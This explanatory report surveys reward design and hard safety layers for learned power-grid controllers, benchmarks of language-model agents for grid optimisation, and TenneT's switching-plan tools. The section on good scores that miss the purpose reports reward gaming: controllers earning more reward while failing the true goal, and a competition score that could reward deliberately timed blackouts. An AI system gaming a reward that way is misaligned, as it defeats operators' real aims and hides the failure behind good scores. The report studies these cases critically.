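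A reward that only forbids failure has a different problem, because it doesn't warn the controller that failure is approaching. *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading* (2021) describes a controller that received +1 for each step the grid survived and −1 when it failed, with no signal as lines approached their limits. After 5,000 training episodes, it still couldn't run a 14-node grid for more than 50 steps. Longer tasks also make it harder to learn which decision caused a failure. The benchmark *RL2Grid* (2025) requires a month of operation in five-minute steps, so any of more than 8,000 decisions might have caused a blackout at the end.

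With an adjustable multiplier, the designer doesn't have to guess the penalty. The designer sets a tolerance instead, and training raises the multiplier for as long as violations exceed it. In the two-plant city, a multiplier that starts at zero and rises by $1 after each training round with an overload will reach $31. That is just above the $30 threshold, so the secure dispatch becomes cheaper, the overload disappears and the multiplier stops rising. A tolerance of zero expresses "never" and a higher one expresses "prefer not". But training only pushes average violations towards the tolerance, so the policy can still break the limit on a given afternoon. Tu and colleagues' controllers broke limits despite their multipliers.

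In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) combine this approach with a language model. Their controller changes how lines connect at substations (the grid's topology), which reroutes power without changing what any plant produces. They replace the hard limits on voltage and line flow with a safety cost, the weighted share of nodes and lines outside their limits, and train a second critic to predict it.

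The language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, has a narrower role here than in Tu and colleagues' design. After every 200 training steps, it reviews actions that earned a poor reward and proposes alternatives. In one example, three lines in the same corridor were overloaded, the worst at 143% of its limit, and the controller had switched a line elsewhere. The model proposed switching the most overloaded line and another line near its limit. The simulator then runs each proposal and calculates its reward, and the result is added to the training examples alongside the original. A bad suggestion therefore receives a low reward, whereas in Tu and colleagues' method a mistaken score from the language model enters the reward unless an expert catches it. This process increases training time from about 5 hours to 35.

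On a 118-node grid, the resulting controller kept the simulation running for an average of 357 five-minute steps, or just under 30 hours, compared with less than 8 hours for a standard learned controller. Lines were overloaded 0.42% of the time instead of 1.03%, and voltage violations occurred 1.7% of the time instead of 4.3%. On a 36-node grid, a controller trained with physics-based rules instead of a language model had the lowest overload rate of all, 0.45% against 0.82%, but blacked out in half the time, so overload rate alone doesn't show which controller keeps a grid running longer.

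With the settings as printed, though, the safety penalty is always zero, because the tolerance is 1 and the critic that predicts the safety cost can only output values between 0 and 1. The training cost also puts a weight of 0.9 on voltage and 0.1 on overloads, while the formula for the final evaluation puts 0.1 on voltage and 0.9 on overloads. These may be misprints. If Zhang and colleagues did use these settings, the penalty can't explain the results, and the controller trained mainly on the aim with the least weight in its evaluation.

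A hard safety layer is separate from the reward and blocks or changes any of the policy's actions that break a rule before they reach the equipment. The best-documented examples come from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that RTE, the French system operator, has organised since 2019. Contestants submit controllers for a simulated grid that moves in five-minute steps, and a run ends when the grid can no longer supply every customer.

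For the 2022 edition, Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues built an example controller with such a layer (*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, 2022). Their learned policies tended to change many generators at once, which often ended the run early, so a hand-written rule limits the size of each change. Another rule keeps the policy inactive until some line reaches 99% of its capacity. The team chose 99% because it gave the best score in validation, so the competition's scoring determined part of the safety layer as well. An operator who expected to lose a line would want to act much sooner.

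Contestants rely on these layers too. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* that all ten leading teams on both tracks of the 2020 competition simulated an action before taking it. They conclude that the teams with learned policies did not fully trust those policies.

A hard layer is the best of these methods for limits that must never be broken, because it doesn't depend on what the policy learned. However, it relies on the model behind the check, and it can't handle cases where every action breaks some limit. If plant B can produce only 20 MW, no action can both keep A ≤ 60 and fully supply the city, so a layer that requires both rejects every action. Somebody has to write a fallback that ranks the limits, as AEMO does with its penalty factors.

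### Good scores that miss the purpose

A reward only approximates what people want, so a controller can score well without achieving their goal. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine deliberately flawed rewards and found that more capable controllers often earned more reward while doing worse on the true goal. In a simulation of cars joining a motorway, where the reward seemed to favour fast traffic, smaller networks let a car merge, while larger ones earned more reward by stopping it.

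The grid competitions have produced milder cases. The first, in 2019, scored controllers on spare capacity. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) defines a line's margin x as the unused share of its rating and awards 1 − (1 − x)² points for it. Relieving a line from 90% to 80% of its rating earns 0.17 points, and relieving one from 20% to 10% earns 0.03, so the score favours relieving heavily loaded lines. The competition expressed "never" as a score of zero. An illegal action lost all points for that step, and a blackout lost all points for the scenario, so a controller that failed in the last five minutes scored no better than one that failed in the first.

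In the 2020 competition, surviving a scenario earned 80 points, and cutting the cost of energy losses could earn 20 more. No team earned any of those 20 points. The winning team, from the Chinese company Baidu, had trained its controller on survival time alone. The organisers allowed this by letting contestants choose their own reward, but it left out the first half of "keep costs down without risking supply". Marot and colleagues later wondered what incentive would have made contestants try to cut costs.

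The scoring in the 2021 competition came closest to rewarding deliberate blackouts. Contestants' controllers could warn an imaginary operator of trouble, and these warnings made up 30% of the score. For this part, a controller got 100 points if it survived, −200 if it failed without a useful warning, and 100 if it failed about 35 minutes after a warning in the right area. A controller that had already given a warning and was likely to fail anyway could therefore gain 300 points by causing the blackout at the right time. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, looked for this in the failures of the two best entries and found no sign of it.

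Their follow-up experiment shows that comparing controllers by their number of useful warnings can be misleading. With a simple alarm rule, a controller that never acted gave useful warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios, and one that tried to fix problems gave them in 10. A better alarm rule raised the figures to 21 and 13. The passive controller looked like the better assistant because failures are easier to predict when the controller doesn't try to prevent them.

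Carbon neutrality was the theme in 2022, but the score counted blackouts, energy losses and the cost of the controller's actions, not emissions. The theme appeared only in the scenarios, where fossil fuels supplied less than 3% of the electricity.

The next year's score did reward controllers for wasting less renewable power. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the winner, the French company Artelys, reports that Artelys scored 64.96 and the runner-up 64.11. The runner-up scored higher on renewables (98.1 against 85.1), while Artelys scored higher on warnings (61.13 against 48.97). The published figures fit weights of 60% for operation, 25% for warnings and 15% for renewables. If the organisers had moved five percentage points from warnings to renewables, the runner-up would have won.

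All of these cases come from simulation. There seems to be no published account of a learned controller earning a high reward on a live grid or in a working building while defeating the reward's purpose. This is only weak reassurance, because few learned controllers have directly controlled a grid, and a live system has no game-over screen or leaderboard to expose a bad trade-off. For example, a controller that ran power lines slightly too hot for years would be hard to catch.

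### What training hides

Anyone can look up ERCOT's $4,500 penalty, which limits how much can be spent to prevent an overload, and staff can change it once the regulator agrees. A learned policy contains no such figure. The example controller by Serré and colleagues has more than half a million weights, none of which is a price. The reward function is still readable, but it doesn't fully describe the policy, because other training choices affect the trade-off as much as the stated penalties do.

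The setpoints a controller learns also depend on the failure rate in its simulator. In the 2021 competition, a simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day, far more often than most real lines fail. Suppose the two-plant city trains a controller this way, and any line failure at A = 100 blacks out the city. Preventing the blackout by running at A = 60 costs an extra $1,200 an hour, so the controller learns to do so if the reward function's penalty for a blackout is more than $28,800. If the simulated lines fail only once a year, the penalty has to exceed $10.5 million. With a penalty of $1 million, a controller trained on daily failures would keep plant B running, while one trained on yearly failures would leave it idle, even though their reward functions are identical.

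The published reward may also be the last of several that designers tried. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes testing multiple versions before choosing one that prioritizes survival time over economy. Tu and colleagues' policy also depends on every score the language model gave and every correction the expert made.

Engineers can still test a finished policy by running it through thousands of simulated situations, seeing when it allows an overload to save money, and estimating the implied price of an overload. But the estimate holds only for situations like the ones they tried, and they have to retrain the policy to lower that price.

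A policy can also go out of date without warning. Tu and colleagues use a state that contains demand and past output but no fuel prices. If plant B's price fell from $50 to $15 per MWh, an optimiser would switch to B at its next run. A policy with that state would keep choosing A because its inputs would not have changed.

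## How well do language models turn an operator's words into grid actions?

An operator can tell a language model in one sentence that plant B's fuel has become cheaper, without retraining the model. Researchers have built two kinds of system that act on such a sentence. In the first, the model writes or edits an optimisation problem, in this case by lowering plant B's cost from 50 to 15, and an ordinary solver computes the setpoints. In the second, the model chooses the actions itself, such as running plant B at 100 MW, and tests them in a simulator before recommending them.

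Both designs leave the arithmetic to other software, because language models are unreliable at it. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (Chen, Huang and Sun, 2026) tested whether three models could compute the state of a three-node grid without a solver. The best combination of model and prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a short request in plain prose, came within 5% of the right answer in 54% of cases. Putting the request into a structured data format tripled Gemini's average error.

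*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such systems report a number only if a trusted tool computed it and it passed an explicit check. In one of the paper's tests, which scheduled electric car charging, a language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered as a version that called a solver. The rule guards against calculation errors, but the model still decides what problem to give the solver.

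### Requests with and without numbers

ProOPF, the benchmark by Shen and colleagues, tests that decision. Four power engineers drew 121 tasks from published research and wrote a correct program for each. The language model has to write its code for MATPOWER, a free software package for power flow calculations. Requests either give numbers or describe a situation, and they either fit the standard OPF problem or need a new cost term, constraint or type of decision. Combining the two distinctions gives four levels:

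| Level | Example of a request | Cases | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: numbers, standard problem | Multiply demand at node 1 by 1.5 and cap the generators at node 32 at 500 MW | 36 | 94.44% |
| 2: situation, standard problem | Industrial demand at node 3 falls late at night and the voltage at node 8 rises | 30 | 6.67% |
| 3: numbers, changed problem | Multiply demand at node 1 by 1.5 and add a penalty, with a weight of 10, on differences in phase angle | 29 | 37.93% |
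| 4: situation, changed problem | Add the same penalty while maintenance reduces a generator's maximum output | 26 | 0% |

The main comparison includes six general models, most of them from late 2025. When the prompt included worked examples, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 did best on level 1, each getting 34 of 36 cases right, but none of the six got more than 2 of 30 right on level 2. DeepSeek-r1, an older model reported in an appendix, got 5 of the 30 level 2 cases right. No general model solved any level 4 case.

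Two remedies helped. Shen and colleagues generated 12,000 further examples and used them to fine-tune a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B, which means that they continued its training on this one kind of task. Its score rose from zero to 33.30% on level 2 and to 11.54% on level 4. (A second table in the paper swaps the figures for levels 2 and 3, but the text supports these, and 33.3% is 10 cases out of 30 and no whole number out of 29.)

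The other remedy was a longer prompt with sample programs, instructions for changing MATPOWER problems, and guidelines for turning a description into parameter changes. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored between 23% and 27% on both levels.

### Misunderstanding or strict marking?

The fall from 94% to 7% suggests that the models can follow instructions but can't tell what a situation means for the grid. Shen and colleagues conclude roughly the same, writing that the models fail to connect descriptions such as "heavy load" to quantities. But the sample cases show that level 2 doesn't require any quantities.

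One sample request describes a 14-node grid late at night. Industrial demand at node 3 has fallen, lightly loaded lines are pushing up the voltage at node 8, and the operator needs to disconnect capacitors at node 5 to keep the voltage below its limit. The model has to write a function that takes the new values as inputs, checks that each has moved in the right direction and runs the solver. A grading program then supplies the values, setting real demand at node 3 to 89.49 MW in one run and 84.78 MW in another. The answer counts as correct only if the total cost matches, within a small tolerance, that of the engineers' program, which is 7,889.24 in the first run and 7,698.58 in the second.

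Demand at that node is normally 94.2 MW, so the grader's values for "significantly reduced" are cuts of 5% or 10%. An operator might have meant 40%, but that wouldn't change the model's score. For the heatwave request in the two-plant city, a model would have to recognise that the line ratings fall, and somebody else would choose between 55 and 50 MW.

Even this narrower task is strict, because the model has to pick the same inputs as the engineers. For the night-time request, they chose four: real and reactive demand at node 3, the capacitors at node 5, and the maximum voltage allowed at node 8. The last is a strange choice because the request is about keeping the voltage below its limit, but the grader's values raise that limit to 1.113 or 1.166 times the nominal voltage, well above a typical ceiling of 1.05. A function that left the limit alone would arguably fit the request better, but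 it would fail because it would have no input for the fourth value. The programs are written in MATLAB, which matches inputs by position, so listing the right four in a different order would also fail unless the grader corrects for this.

Scores fall quickly when a case counts as correct only if every choice in it is correct. If a model agreed with the engineers on each of four inputs 80% of the time, independently, it would get 41% of cases right. If it agreed on each input half the time, it would get 6% right, which is about the best score in the main comparison. A model can therefore score near zero while making many of the individual choices correctly.

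Coding errors lower the scores as well. GPT-5.2 got only a third of the level 1 cases right, although it very likely understood an instruction to multiply demand by 1.5. Shen and colleagues found that its programs were usually correct when they ran, but many didn't run because of syntax errors or invalid solver settings. DeepSeek-r1 scored 94.44% on level 1 with worked examples in the prompt and 5.56% without them. The requests were the same, so the examples must have helped mainly with the code.

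The pattern is similar when the problem's structure has to change. On levels 3 and 4, most models identified the need for this change in 60% to 72% of cases, far more often than they produced a correct program. With the longer prompt, GPT-5.2 did as well on level 4 as on level 2 (26.92% and 26.67%), which suggests that the structural change adds little difficulty once the model has sample code to copy. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) addresses the weakness in writing code by testing which functions of a software package a model knows, then adding the missing documentation to the prompt before the model writes any code.

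Coding can't be the whole explanation, though. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote working MATPOWER code for nearly all of level 1, but got only 2 of 30 cases right on level 2, which uses the same package. The difference must come from the unfamiliar input format, the choice of inputs, or both, and the experiments don't separate them. The longer prompt combined coding help with advice on interpretation, so either could have produced the gain.

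Fine-tuning has the same problem. Shen and colleagues generated the training requests from charts in which experts had linked events, such as a heatwave, to the parameters they affect. A model trained on these requests learns the code format and the experts' conventions together. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model that had solved nothing before fine-tuning, scored 36.70% on level 2 afterward, more than any of the large general models. Its higher score probably doesn't reflect a better understanding of heatwaves than Gemini's. The fine-tuned Qwen model also scored 30% on situations missing from its training charts, so it hadn't just memorized answers.

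Strict marking is fair to the extent that following conventions is part of the job in a control room. If the staff take a heatwave warning to mean lower limits for generators as well as lines, a model that changes only the line limits has made a mistake, even if its reading would be sensible elsewhere. But strict marking measures agreement with four engineers, so a system operator would need to repeat the test with its own staff's answers.

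The grading can also pass a wrong program, because it compares only the total cost. In the two-plant city without N-1 security, the cheapest dispatch puts 50 MW on each line, so lowering the ratings from 60 to 55 MW for the heatwave leaves the cost at $2,000 an hour. A program that ignored the heatwave would therefore pass. With N-1 security, the same omission would change the cost from $3,350 to $3,200 an hour, and the program would fail.

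### A solved problem can still be the wrong one

ProOPF scores a model's first program, but a working system can let the model try again when the solver reports an error. In *From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization*, Hu, Zhao and Yue (2025) used GPT-4 in such a system for unit commitment, the choice of which plants to run.

The user supplies a description, a table of generators and the demand for each hour. GPT-4 copies these into fixed fields, and a program checks them, for instance that no plant's minimum output exceeds its maximum. GPT-4 then writes code for Gurobi, a commercial solver. If the solver reports an error or finds no solution, or if the schedule conflicts with the description, GPT-4 receives a diagnosis and edits the problem, for up to five rounds.

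Hu and colleagues report success in all their test scenarios, which had between 3 and 100 generators. They write that the loop clearly outperformed a single attempt but give no figures for the single attempt. The task resembles level 1 of ProOPF because the description contains every number, so GPT-4 didn't have to infer any values from an event such as a heatwave.

Hu and colleagues measure accuracy by the gap between the cost of the best schedule the solver found and the lowest cost it could not rule out. A small gap shows that the schedule is close to the cheapest one for the problem the solver received, whether or not that problem matched the request. If GPT-4 left out the limit on how fast a plant can change its output, the gap could still be zero. They also check each schedule against the original constraints, which is the more useful test here.

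A repair loop adds a risk, because "no solution" is sometimes the right answer. If plant B is limited to 20 MW, for instance, a model that edits constraints until the solver succeeds could raise plant A's limit from 60 to 80 MW. AEMO's program would also run A at 80 MW, but because of its published penalty factors. Hu and colleagues intend their system to report conflicts in the user's data. Since the loop allows edits to constraints as well as code, an operator would want to see every edit before trusting the schedule.

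*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) gives the language model less freedom. Its agents, which are language models that call software tools and act over several steps, choose from seven fixed tools instead of writing the optimisation problem. These tools can solve a test grid, change demand at a node or simulate the loss of a line. The requests are explicit, such as "Increase the load for bus 10 to 50MW". Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, solved a standard 118-node grid in every run. Since the same solver does the calculation each time, this mainly shows that models from 2025 could pick the right tool.

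In one logged run on that grid, the solver reported success even though the generators produced 3,868 MW and customers drew 4,242 MW. The result is 374 MW short, so it can't describe a working grid. GridMind is designed to reject any mismatch larger than a tiny fraction of a megawatt, but its automatic quality check scored the solution 7.2 out of 10 and found no broken limits. The language model did flag the gap in its answer, which listed incorrect demand reporting as a possible cause and included a recommendation to check the result before anyone relied on it.

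GridMind also received one vaguer request, to find the five most critical lines. Five of the six models named the same lines and gave 137% as the highest overload. GPT-5 Mini named one different line and gave 165%. Either the other five models missed the worst overload, or GPT-5 Mini reported a false number despite having a reliable solver. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' architecture and training but don't determine which answer is correct.

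GridMind has no reference answer for which failures are critical because it doesn't define "critical". Simulating each failure one at a time is easy on a grid of this size, but the results could be ranked by the highest overload, the number of overloaded lines or the number of customers cut off. GridMind lets the language model balance these criteria without fixed weights. Two models can therefore rank the same simulation results differently, and an operator has no stated rule for choosing between the rankings.

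### Agents that choose the actions

An agent can also skip the optimisation problem and propose actions directly. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to bring a grid back within its limits. A language model receives a description of the grid and a list of violated limits, and returns a list of actions in a fixed format. These can include opening or closing switches, adding batteries and setting their output, and cutting customers' demand. Another part of the system carries out the plan on a simulated copy of the grid and checks whether it removed the violations or caused new ones. If the plan doesn't improve the grid's state, the system restores the copy and prompts the model for another plan.

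The tests used three small standard grids with up to 29 violations at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini cleared all the violations in every scenario. Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano, did so in 63% and 44% of scenarios, respectively. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the fastest, at under 6 seconds on average.

The prompt ranks switches first, batteries second and cuts to demand last. This ranking does the same job as AEMO's penalty factors, but it is in words, and the models applied it differently. Only 3% of GPT-4.1 nano's actions cut demand, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may explain its failures in scenarios where cuts were necessary. An optimiser with a high penalty on cutting demand would also avoid cuts while it had an alternative, but would make them as soon as it had none.

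A success rate of 100% also doesn't show how disruptive the repairs were. A Grid-Agent plan succeeds if no limit is broken at the end, so a plan that cuts off a fifth of the demand counts the same as one that closes a single switch. Zhang and colleagues prefer plans with few actions and no cuts, but they haven't compared the plans with those of an OPF solver, so the results don't show how many customers lost power unnecessarily. The system also looks better than it should because the agent may put a battery at any node, which an operator in the middle of a shift usually can't do.

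Grid-Agent checks only for limits that the grid is currently violating. In the two-plant city, it would find nothing to repair at A = 100, even though the failure of one line could black out the city.

Rojas and colleagues gave their GPT-4o agent, GridDebugAgent, a task that includes such failures. It had to repair grids that had gone outside their limits after losing equipment. The agent fully repaired 17 of 39 cases (44%) and reduced the total violations by 52.3%. Without the tools, GPT-4o repaired no cases on two of the three test grids and 23.1% on the third, so the simulator clearly helped. The two studies used different grids, models and actions, so the gap between 44% and Grid-Agent's 100% doesn't show which design is better.

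### A vocabulary of two commands

Limiting what a model can propose makes its output easier to check. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) does this for wildfire shutoffs, in which a utility switches off lines in dangerous weather so that they can't start a fire. The remaining lines may then overload. Switching off one or two more can help by rerouting the power.

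The model, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, has only two commands: open a named line, which it can use up to three times, or do nothing. Before anyone acts on an answer, a program can check that it is in the right format and names no more than three lines, all still in service. If no answer passes, the system does nothing.

Chehade and Zhu trained it in two stages. They first used an optimiser to find the best lines to open in simulated shutoffs on a 118-node grid. The optimiser minimised

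Σᵢ cᵢPᵢ + γ Σᵢ Lᵢ

where cᵢ is the cost per megawatt of the generator at node i, Pᵢ is its output, Lᵢ is the demand cut off there and γ is the penalty for each megawatt of it. The language model learned to imitate these answers. The optimiser used the linear "DC" approximation, which ignores voltage, so the second stage trained the model on 440 pairs of its own plans, where one plan in each pair had kept voltages closer to nominal in a full simulation.

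Before fine-tuning, the full simulation could not find a working state for the grid under half of the model's plans. Fine-tuning reduced this to less than 10%. A neural network with a single hidden layer, trained on the optimiser's answers, failed even less often, although a few of its plans were much more expensive. The second stage of training did help in one respect. In scenarios where all the trained systems produced a working grid, the language model that had gone through that stage had the lowest typical voltage deviation.

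It isn't surprising that a small network could compete, because the task contains hardly any language. The model's input is a structured summary of which lines are out, grouped by area, without the demand at each node or the lines' ratings. The operator can't add other information, such as that a hospital has lost its backup generator. Changing γ also requires retraining, so the system is closer to a learned controller than to a translator of an operator's words.

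The restricted format also allows many bad plans. The test grid has 186 lines, and there are about a million ways to open up to three of them. The format checks reject impossible plans but not harmful ones, so Chehade and Zhu suggest generating several plans, simulating each and keeping the best. The best plan can be the one with the lowest cost, the smallest voltage deviation or the lowest weighted sum of the two, with the weight set by the operator's priorities.

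### Knowing what to simulate

A simulator can expose a danger only if someone chooses the right event to simulate. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents make this choice on a 39-node grid. Agents had to find the pairs of lines or transformers that would cause the worst overloads if both failed. The grid has 1,035 possible pairs, of which an agent could simulate 80 and report 20. The main score is the share of the 20 worst pairs that the agent both simulated and reported.

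| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found |
|---|---|
| Simulate the pairs that were most heavily loaded beforehand | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

GPT-5.5 did much better than chance but missed 70% of the worst pairs on average, and its results varied widely between the eight versions of the grid. One of the tools ranked all the pairs by their loading before the failure, so GPT-5.5 could have followed the winning rule and scored 52% by simulating the first 80 on that list. It was better at finding at least one very bad case. The worst pair it simulated was on average 96% as severe as the worst on the grid.

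The smaller models failed in more basic ways. Qwen3.5 appears to have followed a different ranking tool, which worked poorly on this grid. Mistral-Nemo stopped after an average of 28 simulations, although it was allowed 80. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but submitted a report in only one of eight runs, so it lost credit for most of those pairs.

None of the language models tried to make the grid safer by changing the generators' output, although they had a tool for it. A scripted program that did so reduced the average severity of the 20 worst pairs by 7.7%. The benchmark treats this step as optional, so the models didn't disobey an instruction. An operator who asks for the most dangerous failures may well want a remedy too, but would have to ask these agents for it explicitly.

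The test uses the linear approximation, so it ignores voltage problems, and Mylonas and colleagues don't present it as a ranking of models. But it tests whether an agent simulates the failures that matter, which the success rates of Grid-Agent and GridMind don't measure. An agent that misses such a failure can give false reassurance even if it reports every number accurately.

### Do newer models do better?

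Newer models have superseded all the ones with scores here, including GPT-5.5, which was tested in June 2026. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were already old when Hu et al. and Rojas et al. published their results. There seems to be no published ProOPF score for a model from the second half of 2026.

The more recent evidence is encouraging, though it mostly concerns well-specified tasks. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026), released in June, contains 41 families of engineering tasks. An agent receives a structured task and returns a structured answer, and a program recalculates the physics and checks the limits. The strongest agents scored close to the maximum on the benchmark's compact set of tasks, while a smaller open model did worse. Scores were broadly similar on public and held-back tasks, so the agents probably hadn't just memorised the answers.

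*PSS®E*, a commercial program from Siemens, is a more realistic setting than a small test grid. In *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (September 2026), two agents used it to complete representative studies of power flow and the grid's behaviour during disturbances. One agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Code and the other on software from OpenAI, and both called selected functions of the program through a fixed interface. The developers have not yet added the systematic simulation of failures that N-1 security requires.

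On this evidence, a current model would probably make far fewer of the coding errors that lowered GPT-5.2's scores, so the old scores on levels 1 and 3 of ProOPF likely understate what it can do. Level 2 performance is harder to predict, because better coding won't make a model agree with the engineers about which parameters a situation affects. A more capable model might have better reasons not to change the voltage limit at node 8.

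None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can choose a sensible amount when the request doesn't give one. To test that, researchers would have to give the same heatwave request to experienced operators and to a model, then compare the line ratings they choose. If some operators chose 55 MW for the two-plant city and others chose 50 MW, a benchmark that accepts only one cost would mark a model wrong for making the same choice as some of the operators.

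## Where does AI already choose or recommend settings?

The language models in those tests worked on simulated grids. In working control rooms, computers choose settings around the clock, but mostly by older methods. PJM's automatic generation control is a closed-loop system, meaning it signals the plants without waiting for approval, while PJM's five-minute dispatch waits for an operator's approval. An advisory system only recommends settings, and a person applies them.

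Which of these systems count as AI depends on the definition. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) uses the one in US law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". PJM's dispatch program arguably fits, although it solves equations and does not learn from data. Because the label reveals little about how a system works, it is more useful to know who states the goal and in what form, what the system sets, who acts on the result, and who measured how well it works.

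### Switching plans at TenneT

Congestion occurs when a line would have to carry more power than its limits allow. The system operator usually responds with redispatch, paying some plants to produce less and others to produce more. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) puts the cost of managing congestion in Germany at €2.9 billion in 2024. Rerouting power with the grid's existing switches is much cheaper, but there are far too many combinations of switches to check by hand.

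*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes software that searches these combinations for TenneT, the Dutch system operator. The first version uses conventional optimisation, although the paper lists artificial intelligence among its keywords. It mentions machine learning only as a way to speed up later versions.

These switches are inside substations, where lines and generators connect to thick conductors called busbars. A switch called a busbar coupler joins two busbars. Opening it splits one node of the grid into two, which changes the route the power takes.

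Suppose one of the two lines in the two-plant city conducts twice as readily as the other, so it carries 67 of plant A's 100 MW and exceeds its 60 MW rating. If plant A consists of two 50 MW units, opening a coupler at its substation could put one unit on each line. Each line would then carry 50 MW, and plant B could stay off. But if either line failed, one unit would be cut off and the city would lose half its supply. GridOptions discards such arrangements before it starts. It requires at least two lines or transformers on each busbar and rejects any arrangement in which a single failure would isolate part of the grid.

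TenneT's operators check the next day's grid every evening, using forecasts of demand and generation. GridOptions helps them with one part of the 110 kV network that has nine controllable substations. TenneT expressed the goal as five quantities to minimise:

- the loading of lines in normal operation
- the loading of lines after a single failure
- the number of times in the day when switches change
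- the number of couplers open
- the amount of switching at each change

None of the five is measured in money. The tool treats switching as free and leaves out redispatch, so an operator has to judge whether removing a remaining overload is worth paying power plants to change their output.

The search first calculates the line flows for every permitted arrangement in every hour, with and without each failure. It keeps arrangements that stay within the limits for many hours in a row. It then builds a graph of the day with a point for each arrangement in each hour. Each move from one point to the next has a score, which is a weighted sum of the five quantities. A standard shortest-path method finds the route from the first hour to the last with the lowest total score.

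GridOptions draws many sets of weights at random and finds the best plans for each, whereas a dispatch program would need fixed weights, like ERCOT's penalty prices. It groups the plans by the substations they affect. From each group, it keeps the best plan on each objective, the best on average and several with the fewest switching times. This leaves 20 to 30 plans for the day. The simulator that operators already use checks them with the full power flow equations, and a dashboard shows the results side by side.

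The operator can therefore see what each plan would achieve before deciding how much switching to accept for a lower loading. This is a good alternative to fixing that trade-off months in advance, but some choices are still made beforehand. For example, TenneT allows at most three open couplers, and the selection favours plans with few switching times.

Random weights can also miss a plan that an operator might prefer. Suppose three plans differ only in the average loading of the busiest line and the number of switching times: 99% with none, 92% with two, and 75% with three. If each switching time counts as much as w percentage points of loading, the totals are 99, 92 + 2w and 75 + 3w. The middle plan has a lower total than the first only when w is below 3.5, and a lower total than the last only when w is above 17, so no value of w ranks it first. An operator might still prefer it, perhaps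 because the last plan's third change involves a switch that nobody can operate remotely. GridOptions reduces this problem by keeping several plans for each set of weights. At w = 3, the middle plan ranks second.

In its first deployment, the tool did not run the full search each day, because the search took too long and operators would have had to understand a new set of unfamiliar plans every evening. TenneT instead ran the search offline on past days and chose a fixed shortlist, to be updated perhaps once a month after discussion with the operators. Each evening, the software only calculated how the shortlisted plans would perform the next day. Choosing from familiar plans is safer, but the shortlist may not include the best plan for an unusual day.

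Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. If these are relative reductions, a 10% cut removes an overload only if the line would otherwise be at 111% of its rating or less, and a 20% cut only if it would be at 125% or less. On one example day, if all the couplers had stayed closed, there would have been several hours in which a failure could have caused overloads. Switching two substations in the morning removed this risk in all but one hour. These figures come from the tool's developers, who don't report how many days the figures cover or how much redispatch the tool has avoided.

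### Can the tool find every reasonable plan?

A later method does away with the weights. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, use four objectives from TenneT's work. If gₜ is the arrangement of switches in hour t, and r is the reference arrangement with all couplers closed, the four are

L = maxₜ L(gₜ, t)

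d = maxₜ d(gₜ)

w = the number of hours in which gₜ differs from gₜ₋₁

z = the number of hours in which gₜ differs from r

L is the highest loading of any line in any hour after the worst single failure, and d is the largest number of extra couplers open at once. A plan that opens two couplers at 8 a.m. and closes them at 6 p.m. has d = 2, w = 2 and z = 10. The method keeps every plan unless another plan is at least as good on all four objectives and better on at least one.

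An exact search is possible because operators want few changes. If each hour could use any of 100 arrangements, a day would have 10⁴⁸ possible plans. With at most three changes, there are only 2,048 ways to divide the day into blocks of consecutive hours. These divisions all draw on the same 300 possible blocks, so the method can find the arrangement with the lowest loading for each block once and reuse it.

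On Dutch operational data for a highly congested day, the method took under three minutes, after a separate step that calculated the line flows. It found plans with few changes and no overloads that had been missed by an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and recombines its best plans. Groeneveld and colleagues didn't compare the method with GridOptions. The line flows come from the linear approximation, so a plan without overloads could still have unacceptable voltages.

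Their objectives differ from the five in the first version of GridOptions. They add time spent away from the reference arrangement, and drop loading in normal operation and the amount of switching at each change. Closing one coupler now counts as one change, and so does swapping three open couplers for three others, which takes at least six operations. "Limit the switching" has therefore had more than one exact meaning even within TenneT.

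Operators also want some things that were in neither list. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed switching arrangements to operators, asked "would you switch this topology, and if not why?", and turned the answers into constraints for an optimiser. Engineers at TenneT and the Elia Group, which runs grids in Belgium and Germany, worked on this together. Asking about specific arrangements is probably a better way to discover a missing limit than asking operators to list all their requirements in advance, because people find it easier to object to a specific plan. However, it can only reveal objections to the arrangements operators are shown.

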